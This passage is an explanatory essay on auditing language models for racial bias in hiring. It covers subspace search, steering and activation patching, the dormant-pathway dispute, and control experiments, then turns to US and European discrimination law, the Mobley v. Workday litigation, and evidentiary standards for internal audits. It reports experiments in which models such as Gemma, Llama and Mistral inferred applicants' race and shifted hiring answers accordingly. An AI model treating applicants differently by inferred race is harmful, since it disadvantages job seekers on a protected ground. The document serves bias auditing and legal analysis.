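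The subspace is less clearly about race than its label suggests. The search for it only rewards reproducing the effect of replacing one name with another. Names also indicate gender and may suggest social class, so the subspace could include any of these that affect Gemma's answers. It is also large, spanning 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions.

The subspace generalised poorly. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same kind of admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging within the old subspace lowered the bias score from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. In hiring, using the admissions subspace lowered the score from 7.3 to 2.7, and removing a random subspace lowered it to 4.0, both with little change in acceptance. Much of the admissions subspace's effect on hiring may therefore have had nothing to do with race.

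Llama's results were worse. Averaging within its own hiring subspace raised the bias score from 26.8 to 37.8 and reversed the bias. The acceptance rate rose from 50% to 84.5% for White applicants and fell from 83% to about 20% for Asian applicants.

The averaged directions that Karvonen and Marks used carried over from synthetic scenarios to real résumés. We cannot tell from comparing their study with Nguyen and Tan's whether averages generalise better than learned subspaces, because the studies also differed in other ways. Karvonen and Marks used models several times larger and edited every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token. By that token, Gemma may already have combined the name with the rest of the profile in a way that depends on the prompt's format.

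### Pushing activations further than a résumé would

Steering often makes much larger changes than swapping one résumé for another. Tripathy and Buckmann, for example, steered by up to forty times the average difference between matched mortgage applications. Suppose that résumés in the toy model always produce race values between 1 and 3, and that the score ignores race values below 5 but drops sharply above 5. Steering to a value of 12 would flip the decision even though no applicant's race could ever affect the score, so the experiment would show only a potential dependence.

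Defenders of steering can reply that large pushes make weak effects easier to detect. If the effect is proportional to the push, an auditor can use a push ten times the ordinary size and divide the result by ten. The auditor can check this assumption by also measuring the effect of ordinary pushes. These may flip too few decisions to detect, but they should still change the probability of "Yes", which is a more sensitive measure.

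Patching largely avoids the problem because the inserted value comes from a real résumé, but combining that value with a different résumé can still be unusual. Putting the representation of race from a Howard résumé into a Georgetown résumé creates a realistic combination, since Georgetown has Black graduates and the model has probably encountered text about them. Putting it into a résumé that states the applicant is White might produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes.

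### Dormant pathways

Even a patch with ordinary values can make a model behave in a way it normally does not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen when the patched direction is a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. A disconnected direction varies with the input but doesn't affect anything later in the model. A dormant direction barely varies with the input, but changing it would change the output. Patching along the mixture can use the variation in the disconnected direction to change the dormant one.

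Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It computes three numbers and then an output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though the third number hasn't changed.

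In a hiring version of the network, the first number is an applicant's race, r, and the third is their qualifications, q. The activation is (r, 0, q) and the score is 2 × h₂ + h₃, which always equals q, so the model doesn't use race. But if an auditor patches along the same mixed direction from an applicant whose race value is higher by 4, the second number becomes 2 and the score rises by 4. If the two applicants' colleges also differ in prestige, and prestige affects q, the auditor might wrongly attribute the resulting gap in their scores to race.

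Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to predict the last word of sentences such as one in which Mary and John visit a store and John then gives some milk to someone. The right answer is Mary. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name came first, both in the MLP of layer 8, a block that processes each token separately, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

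The table shows how much of GPT-2's preference for the right name each patch removed. Above 100%, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Every number | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP normally carried the information about the names' order, removing a part that can't affect the output should have made little difference, and replacing everything should have worked reasonably well. Neither happened. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, which suggests that GPT-2 actually uses the direction there.

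Dormant pathways are easy to find in an MLP because it has so many disconnected directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch, and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the answer.

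Nguyen and Tan searched in the residual stream, which makes a dormant pathway less likely but doesn't rule it out. Using the plain difference between group averages also helps guard against dormant pathways. Activations along a dormant direction, by definition, hardly differ between the groups, so that direction contributes almost nothing to the difference. Dividing by standard deviations, as Karvonen and Marks did, can change the direction and weaken this protection somewhat.

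Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations normally vary in directions that don't affect later parts of the model, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part.

They illustrate this with the third number in the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right one to patch. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only that remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the test.

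This calculation depends on not rescaling the remainder. Patching along a direction normally means scaling it to length 1, and if we do that, the output reaches 5. The misleading direction's remainder differs only in length, so after rescaling, patching along it also brings the output to 5. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions in this network, whether or not we rescale. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

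Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch in the MLP made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Good directions in their own work often reproduce the expected answer far more reliably, in one study about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single block rarely decides the answer alone, and that three blocks with effects of this size would reliably change it. Their argument seems right for measuring a block's contribution, but an auditor should still be wary of a direction that almost never changes a decision.

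### Two explanations of the same network

Part of this dispute has no experimental solution, because one network can have more than one accurate description. In the adapted hiring network, the score is 2 × h₂ + h₃, which we can rewrite as

score = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

For any real applicant, this equals r − r + q. One auditor can therefore say that the model records race but never uses it, while another can say that it uses race twice and the two uses cancel. Under the second description, the patch along the mixed direction changed only one of the uses, so it revealed a real part of the computation.

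Wu and colleagues describe the copying network this way, as x − x + x, and attribute the ambiguity to linear algebra having no preferred coordinates. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction between the directions is artificial in such a small network, but they think it is more meaningful in a real model, where changing the coordinates would mix blocks that seem to do different jobs. They also doubt that strong effects that cancel almost exactly are common, although researchers have found some attention heads that counteract others.

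For the applicants, the two descriptions are equivalent, because changing someone's race value never changes the score. The difference matters more under a legal or technical definition that depends on the steps inside a program. Datta and colleagues' definition of a proxy, for example, could apply to the second description but not the first. An auditor can avoid some of the difficulty by reporting the effect of a stated intervention, such as "inserting Howard's representation of race raised the probability of 'Yes' by 3 points", without claiming to have found the only mechanism.

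### Which control answers which objection

A random-direction control addresses the objection that any disturbance of the same size would have changed the answer. For the college test, an auditor could repeat the edit with random directions and check that the gap between the colleges remains. The auditor would also need to compare overall interview rates, since the gap would also disappear if the edit made the model reject everyone.

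A random direction is too easy a control for a direction found by optimisation. The search tries many directions and keeps the one that changes the answer most, so that direction will beat a random one even if the model doesn't normally use the attribute. A fairer comparison is to run the same search where there is nothing to find, for instance in a block with random weights. If the search finds an equally effective direction there, the original result is not evidence that the model actually uses the attribute.

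A placebo control, such as the same-race pairs of names in the mortgage test, addresses the objection that any change of name or college would have the same effect. For the college test, a more useful control would be a prestige direction computed from colleges that differ in standing but have similar racial associations. If removing the race direction closed the gap and removing the prestige direction did not, it would be hard to argue that the models were responding to prestige. Comparing the two would also help detect collateral removal, which makes erasure hard to interpret.

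An in-range control addresses the objection to extreme steering by inserting only values that real résumés produce, ideally from the other member of a matched pair. The control alone cannot rule out a dormant pathway. In the copying network, the misleading patch used a position from a real input, but it changed the second number to 2, and that number is always 0 in normal use. The auditor therefore has to check everything the later layers respond to, not only the position along the direction under test. Requiring the whole activation to match one from a real input would be too strict, because the correct patch results in (1, 0, 5), which no input to the copying network produces.

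### When a potential dependence becomes actual

A model's use of race can change with the prompt, so it may be worth knowing that a model could use race even if it doesn't under the prompt tested. When Karvonen and Marks signalled race with names in a simple hiring prompt, Mistral's interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by about 2 percentage points. Adding a description of Meta increased the difference to more than 11 points, even though the résumés and the instructions not to discriminate stayed the same.

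Karvonen and Marks explored whether an internal test could have predicted this. They used sparse autoencoders to find features about a quarter of the way through each model, and ranked them by their estimated effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No". Models with more race and gender features near the top of the ranking tended to become more biased in the realistic prompts. They call the correlation only suggestive, since they had few models and could have run the analysis in many ways. Their attempts to predict which instructions against bias would fail gave inconsistent results.

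## Whether the law treats an inferred attribute as a ground of decision

Suppose an auditor rules out prestige, dormant pathways and every other explanation, and proves that an employer's model inferred from the Howard line that an applicant was Black and rejected the applicant for that reason. Nobody at the employer told the model to consider race or knew that it did. A US court would still have to decide whether this was disparate treatment or, at most, disparate impact.

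The answer affects which defences and damages are available under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. An employer can use a business justification to defend against a disparate impact claim but not a claim of intentional discrimination, and only victims of intentional discrimination can win compensatory and punitive damages.

### The argument that it is disparate treatment

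The best support for this view is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects gay and transgender employees. The Court asked whether changing the employee's sex would have changed the outcome. An employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, has fired him because of sex. Sex need not be the only cause or the employer's main concern. Auditors can run a similar test by changing only a model's internal representation of race and checking whether its decision changes.

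The Court also imagined an application form with a single box to tick for anyone who is Black or Catholic. An employer who rejected everyone who ticked it would break the law, even if the employer deliberately avoided learning any individual's race or religion. That employer knows what the box means, but an employer who buys a screening model may not know that it sorts applicants by race.

An employer that uses a model's inference about race may still be liable even if the inference is uncertain or helps to predict job performance. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), a clothing chain rejected a Muslim applicant after a manager came to believe, without confirming it, that she wore her headscarf for religious reasons. The Supreme Court held that an employer can discriminate without actual knowledge, because even an unsubstantiated suspicion can motivate a decision. In *Los Angeles Department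 of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department made women pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The Court held that this discriminated against individual women, although the generalisation was true.

### The argument that it needs a person's intent

*Feeney* (1979) is the main authority on the other side. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs when, as Hellman notes, 97.7% of veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the preference, finding that the legislature had adopted it in spite of its effect on women, not "because of" it. By that standard, an employer who never thought about race has not discriminated intentionally, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

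*Feeney* was a constitutional case about a state government, but courts have applied similar reasoning to Title VII. In *Wood v. City of San Diego* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an employer's knowing that a policy adversely affects a protected group is not enough to establish disparate treatment.

In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a decision based on years of service is not automatically a decision based on age, even though the two are correlated. A company had fired a 62-year-old employee, allegedly to stop his pension from vesting, and vesting depended on years of service. Such a firing could still be age discrimination if the employer used closeness to vesting as a proxy for age, targeting employees because it assumed they were older.

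A model that marks down Howard for its supposed lack of prestige resembles the employer who cares only about the pension, while one that does so because it infers race resembles the employer who uses the pension to target older workers. Mediation analysis could help distinguish the two. But *Hazen Paper* is about what an employer assumes, and a court might not attribute a model's learned association to the employer.

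The intent argument is strongest when nobody knew what the model was doing, and weaker once an employer keeps using the model after reading the auditor's findings. The officials in *Feeney* and *Wood* knew that a neutral rule would affect groups unequally, but an employer who knows that a model rejects some applicants because it infers that they are Black knows that the rule is not neutral. A court could reasonably treat continued use as a choice to discriminate, although the employer could cite *Wood* to argue otherwise.

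### Neutral criteria that someone chose for their racial effects

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, but they may not use essays to recreate the system the Court struck down. The Court did not settle whether a university may adopt a race-neutral preference partly to admit more minority students. Hellman has argued elsewhere that such preferences are constitutional, but other legal scholars disagree.

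The Justice Department took the restrictive side in July 2025, in the Office of the Attorney General's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025). It defines an unlawful proxy as a seemingly neutral criterion that an organisation intentionally uses as a substitute for a protected characteristic. This covers criteria that the organisation selects because they correlate with race or sex, or adopts to advantage or disadvantage people on those grounds. One example is recruiting at certain institutions mainly because of their racial composition.

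In the department's view, an employer who told a model to prefer Howard graduates to hire more Black employees would therefore risk breaking federal law. The models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Howard and Morehouse without any such instruction, and the definition does not clearly cover them because nobody selected the criterion. Under this guidance, evidence of a racial preference from inside a model would mainly be a reason to investigate what the employer and the developer intended.

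### The federal retreat from disparate impact

If using an inferred attribute does not count as disparate treatment, the applicant can still claim disparate impact, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing it. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* traces the change to an executive order of April 2025 that told agencies to give such cases low priority. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff to close all disparate impact investigations. Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the commission after it closed an investigation into whether delivery quotas that left little time for bathroom breaks harmed women more than men. A federal judge dismissed the suit in November 2025 because Cross lacked standing, and did not decide whether the new policy was lawful.

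The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). The office would accept liability for unequal outcomes only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination, according to Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

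Former leaders of the agency dispute this reading of the law. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports their objections that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and that the Supreme Court has long enforced both the disparate-treatment and disparate-impact provisions.

Other agencies have also abandoned disparate impact. The Transportation Department rescinded its rule in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule from the Department of Health and Human Services that does the same for health care.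 The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.

The EEOC is preparing to rescind parts of the guidelines on how employers can show that a test with unequal results is job-related. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

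Title VII still prohibits disparate impact discrimination, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place. A rejected job applicant can still sue over disparate impact, but a patient or student usually can't, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties may not enforce the disparate impact rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. When an agency rescinds those rules, claims under Title VI require proof of intentional discrimination.

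The retreat from disparate impact makes the disparate treatment argument more important. When disparate impact was a realistic option, an applicant could challenge a biased model without proving how it worked. Now the case may depend on whether the model used race and whether that use counts as treatment. If courts also require proof of a person's intent, a hospital's model could infer patients' race and assign some of them worse care because of it, without violating any federal rule that anyone is willing or able to enforce.

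### *Mobley v. Workday*

The real case closest to the Howard example is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. The first plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a degree from Morehouse, the other historically Black college in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Mobley alleges that from 2017 on he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

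Workday argued that Mobley never disclosed his protected traits. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday's software could perceive that he was Black and over 40 from his college, graduation year and work history. But she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Mobley may seek to revive those claims if he finds evidence of intent.

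On this approach, proof that a model inferred race would not be enough to establish disparate treatment. But the ruling comes from one trial court, concerned only what Mobley had alleged, and did not discuss *Bostock*. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the tools' discriminatory effects, and evidence that it knew the tools were using race would have raised a harder question.

Lin came close to that question when rejecting Workday's argument that a software vendor can't be liable as an employer's agent. At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that intentionally sells a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers. Lin wrote that if vendors couldn't be liable as agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that situation. The example suggests that screening by college can be intentional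 race discrimination, at least when the vendor knows what the tool does.

The disparate impact claims survived. In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants over 40 join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports Lin's reasoning that the claims share a central question, whether the system has a disparate impact on that age group. In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to HR Dive (2026).

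On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss a claim by a plaintiff who had survived cancer and has asthma. The plaintiff alleges that Workday's tools treat gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with medical treatment as signs of illness. Maatman and colleagues explain that the dispute was over whether the plaintiff had permission to add these proxy allegations. Lin did not rule that using such a proxy is disability discrimination. Lin also allowed claims under California law and dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In the latest ruling, reported on July 7 in Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claim.

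No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies it, and according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company says its technology looks only at job qualifications. It also told HR Dive that its AI tools are "not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics", which could be true even if the tools infer race.

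The plaintiffs may find it hard to test whether they do. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data for them to give legal advice. The judge also declined to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data.

### States that name proxies

Some state rules mention proxies explicitly, which reduces the need to fit them into older categories. California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. They prohibit employers from using an automated system or a selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates on a protected basis, subject to the usual defences. Relevant evidence in such a claim includes whether the employer tested for bias, how good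 the tests were and how the employer responded.

The definition is statistical and does not mention intent. The Howard line might not meet it, since few Black applicants went to Howard. A model's internal estimate of race might meet it, but it is unclear whether an activation is a "characteristic or category" in the regulation's sense. Correlation alone is also not a violation, since the use of the proxy must discriminate.

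Illinois takes a narrower approach. Since January 2026, it has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. An employer can check for a zip code field without examining a model's activations.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful differential impact, so a claim would not have required choosing between them. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect and debated replacing its main duties, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what employers must do now.

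### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law defines direct race discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. Hellman remarks that the distinction is less stark outside the United States, but defendants can still generally offer a justification only for indirect discrimination.

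British courts have long held that direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim for free. That age was then set by law at 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, aged 61, had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council's rule did not mention sex, and the council wanted to help people on low incomes. The House of Lords still held, by three votes to two, that the council had discriminated directly, because Mr James would have swum for free but for his sex.

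The EU's highest court went beyond such exact substitutes in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, so high that customers could hardly read them. Its meters elsewhere were at about 1.7 metres. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The company's unproven claims that Roma people were mainly responsible for tampering with the meters could count as evidence of this. The shopkeeper who brought the case was not Roma, but could still bring a discrimination claim for being disadvantaged alongside the district's residents.

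*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) uses this body of law to challenge the common assumption that algorithmic bias is nearly always indirect. It argues that a model relying on a criterion inseparable from a protected characteristic can discriminate directly without anyone intending it, as the council did in *James*. An employer could not then justify the model by pointing to its accuracy.

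A college is less closely tied to race than the pension age was to sex. Some Howard graduates are not Black, and a model's internal estimate of race will also be wrong about some applicants. But the estimate need not be perfect if the case resembles discrimination by perception. British law protects someone whom an employer treats worse because it wrongly believes they are Black. If a model represents an applicant as Black and rejects them for that reason, the rejection is based on race even if the applicant is not Black.

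Another reply is that *CHEZ* concerns a company's reasons, and software has no reasons or prejudices. This is the European version of the dispute over intent. The objection is easier to answer under *James* than under *Feeney*, because the council's benign purpose in *James* was no defence. But the council had chosen its criterion, whereas an employer may not know what criterion a model has learned. Under Weerts and Binns's two-part test, a claimant would show that a feature can predict the characteristic and that the model uses it. This would establish the ground of a decision without proof of anyone's state of mind, but courts would have to accept the test.

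### What each rule would need from an internal finding

The table assumes an audit that has proved that a model inferred applicants' race and that this affected its output.

| Rule | Is that proof enough? | What else would matter |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution, under *Feeney* | No | Whether officials adopted the model because of its effect on a racial group |
| Title VII treatment, if intent is required | No | Whether someone at the employer or vendor meant the model to use race |
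| Title VII treatment, if but-for causation suffices | Possibly | Whether race changed this applicant's result |
| Title VII impact | Not needed | Unequal selection rates, the practice that caused them and its business justification |
| European direct discrimination | Possibly | Whether a model's use of race counts as a ground without a human reason |
| European indirect discrimination | Not needed | A particular disadvantage for the group and the employer's justification |

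The but-for test applies to an individual decision, whereas most internal audits report averages. Suppose neutralising race would raise the probability of "Yes" by three points for every Black applicant. An applicant at 49% would move to 52% and get an interview, so race was a but-for cause of that applicant's rejection. An applicant at 30% would move to 33% and still be rejected. To help a particular applicant, the auditor would have to rerun that applicant's résumé with the prompt and model the employer used.

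The second applicant might still have a claim. Title VII also forbids an employer from letting race be a "motivating factor" in a decision, even when other factors contributed. But if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court cannot award damages or order it to hire the applicant. It is uncertain whether a shift in a model's probabilities "motivates" an employer that did not know about it.

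### Whether removing race is itself a decision based on race

A developer who accepts the auditor's findings may want to neutralise the race direction, as Karvonen and Marks did. That means labelling texts by race and changing the model with race in mind. Its legality depends partly on whether it counts as hiding race from the model or as adjusting applicants' results by race.

Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, and a critic could say that the edit does this. In the toy model, the first number represents race and its midpoint is 2. The edit moves one applicant's number from 2.8 to 2 and another's from 1.2 to 2. If the model's score falls by five points for each unit of that number, the first applicant gains four points and the second loses four. The size and direction of each change depend on the race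 that the model inferred.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) adds to the risk. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, which a city could justify only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A developer who reruns this year's applications until the racial gap closes is in a similar position. The federal retreat makes this exception less dependable, because the Justice Department now disputes much of the liability an employer would be trying to avoid.

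The Office of the Attorney General also warned that an "intent to influence demographic representation" risks violating federal law, even when the means are neutral. An employer who describes the edit as a diversity measure would invite that objection. Employers also can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied in good faith on the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines, which the agency withdrew in the summer of 2026 (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026).

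Defenders can reply that the original scores, not the edited ones, depended on race. After a successful edit, two applicants who differ only in inferred race receive the same score, as we would expect from a model that had never inferred race. An employer who hides names on résumés also has to think about what reveals race, but few people would call that racial preference. The developer also doesn't need to record any real applicant's race, since Karvonen and Marks computed their directions from synthetic scenarios.

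*Ricci* also supports this side, because the Court said that, before using a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. The same Office of the Attorney General memorandum advises organisations to check neutral criteria rigorously for proxy effects before adopting them. That advice would be odd if the law forbade organisations to remove the proxies they found.

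The defence is most convincing when the edit removes only the use of race. But erasure can make a model that ignored race start to depend on it, as in the earlier lending example. A White applicant who then scored lower than a Black applicant with the same credit history could challenge this as disparate treatment. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of majority groups face no higher burden under Title VII.

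Neutralising race does not always favour minority applicants. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested preferred graduates of historically Black colleges, so the edit mostly helped graduates of Georgetown and Emory. A developer's legal position would be strongest if it finalised the edit before the employer scored any real applicants, applied the same rule to everyone, and checked with matched pairs that the edit had not created a new racial difference.

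## What an internal finding must show to count as evidence

The legal arguments about inferred race work only if someone can prove what the model did. How strong the proof must be depends on its use. A developer who finds that steering along a race direction changes hiring answers can act on weak evidence, because a false alarm leads only to further testing. A regulator deciding whether to open an investigation can also tolerate some false alarms, but investigations are expensive for companies, so the finding should at least hold up on new résumés. A claimant who wants a court to order disclosure must show that the material is relevant and worth the cost of producing it. At trial, the claimant must show that the model more likely than not used race.

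Suppose one model in ten uses race, and an internal test detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 80 that use race and 90 that don't. A regulator would have good reason to examine those 170 models further, but a flag alone would not prove a claimant's case, since slightly more than half of the flagged models don't use race.

An employer that claims its model does *not* use race has the hardest task, because a search that finds no race direction covers only the layers, texts and kinds of pattern that someone examined.

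### Why a failed search proves so little

A probe can also fail because the auditor had too little data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail*, trained probes on six language models to read gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence named the group, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences named it, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, although the models had not changed. Opposing experts could therefore get very different numbers from the same model by choosing different texts.

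If the cue is easy to read wherever it appears, the best possible AUROC depends only on α, the share of texts that contain it:

AUROC = ½ + α(2 − α) ÷ 2

If α is the share of résumés that contain a cue, a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one White applicant includes at least one cue with probability α(2 − α). The best probe ranks those pairs correctly and guesses on the rest, getting half of them right. It therefore scores 0.755 when α is 0.3. When α is 0.05, it scores only 0.549, but on 300 résumés a probe with no information would score above 0.555 about one time in 20. Even the best probe would then fail to detect race more often than not. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

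An employer can more easily support a claim that any effect is small. Suppose it submits 5,000 matched pairs, and the answers differ in 5% of them, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so the employer can rule out a gap outside that range for the cues it tested.

### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

A claimant would normally present an internal audit through an expert witness. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors for judging reliability, which judges can weigh flexibly: testability, peer review, error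 rate, standards for using the method, and acceptance among specialists.

Researchers can test probing, steering and erasure, but the test has to match the claim. Scoring a probe on new résumés tests whether the activations encode race, but the claimant needs to prove that the model uses race. Steering produces predictions that an opponent can try to refute. For example, Cyberey and colleagues checked their steering results by adding gendered names to loan applications. Researchers can test erasure by applying it to a classifier trained not to use the attribute, a test that nullspace projection failed.

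Peer review provides only limited support for an internal finding. Researchers have published peer-reviewed work on all three kinds of method, but they have also published serious criticisms of them. Journal reviewers also have not checked how an expert applied the method to a particular employer's model.

Internal findings are weakest on error rates. None of the probing, steering and erasure studies described above reports how often a method misses a hiring model's dependence on race, or how often it finds a dependence that doesn't exist. An expert who can't supply these rates should say so. Hai and Li measured false alarms for probes, but only for the narrower question of whether a probe can read the attribute at all.

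Experts also have no agreed standards for choosing the layer, the texts or the size of the push. Cyberey and colleagues come closest to a standard with a six-step procedure. The auditor describes how the employer will use the model and what the model must not depend on before computing any direction. But the procedure doesn't specify which texts to use, and that choice alone could determine whether Saul-7B passed.

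Specialists broadly accept probes as evidence that a model encodes a protected attribute, but not that it uses it. They disagree about how much a successful intervention proves, as in the dispute over dormant pathways. They accept LEACE's mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't cover whether the model used the attribute.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. A judge could therefore reasonably exclude probe results offered as proof that a model used race. Activation patching with good controls has a better chance of being admitted, especially if it supports a matched-pair result that the court already accepts. Some state courts still ask mainly whether specialists generally accept a method, a standard that is harder for new techniques to meet.

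### Proposed Rule 707

In June 2025, the federal judiciary's Standing Committee approved for public comment a proposed Rule 707, a separate rule for evidence that AI produces. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised it in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it. The Standing Committee sent the proposal back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from LCJ, which campaigns on the rules of civil litigation.

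No version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would be more than three years before any could take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. It would matter less to internal audits than its subject suggests, because an auditor who testifies about a steering experiment is already subject to Rule 702. It would matter if a party submitted a report written by an AI auditor and called no witness to explain it.

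The committee's draft note is still a useful guide to what judges may look for. It recommends asking whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, the court should usually exclude the result, but validation studies showing a low error rate may overcome the objection. Internal audits offer some explanation but no known error rate.

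Commenters on the proposal disagreed about whether good validation should ever be enough without an expert. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert but allow other proof in exceptional circumstances.

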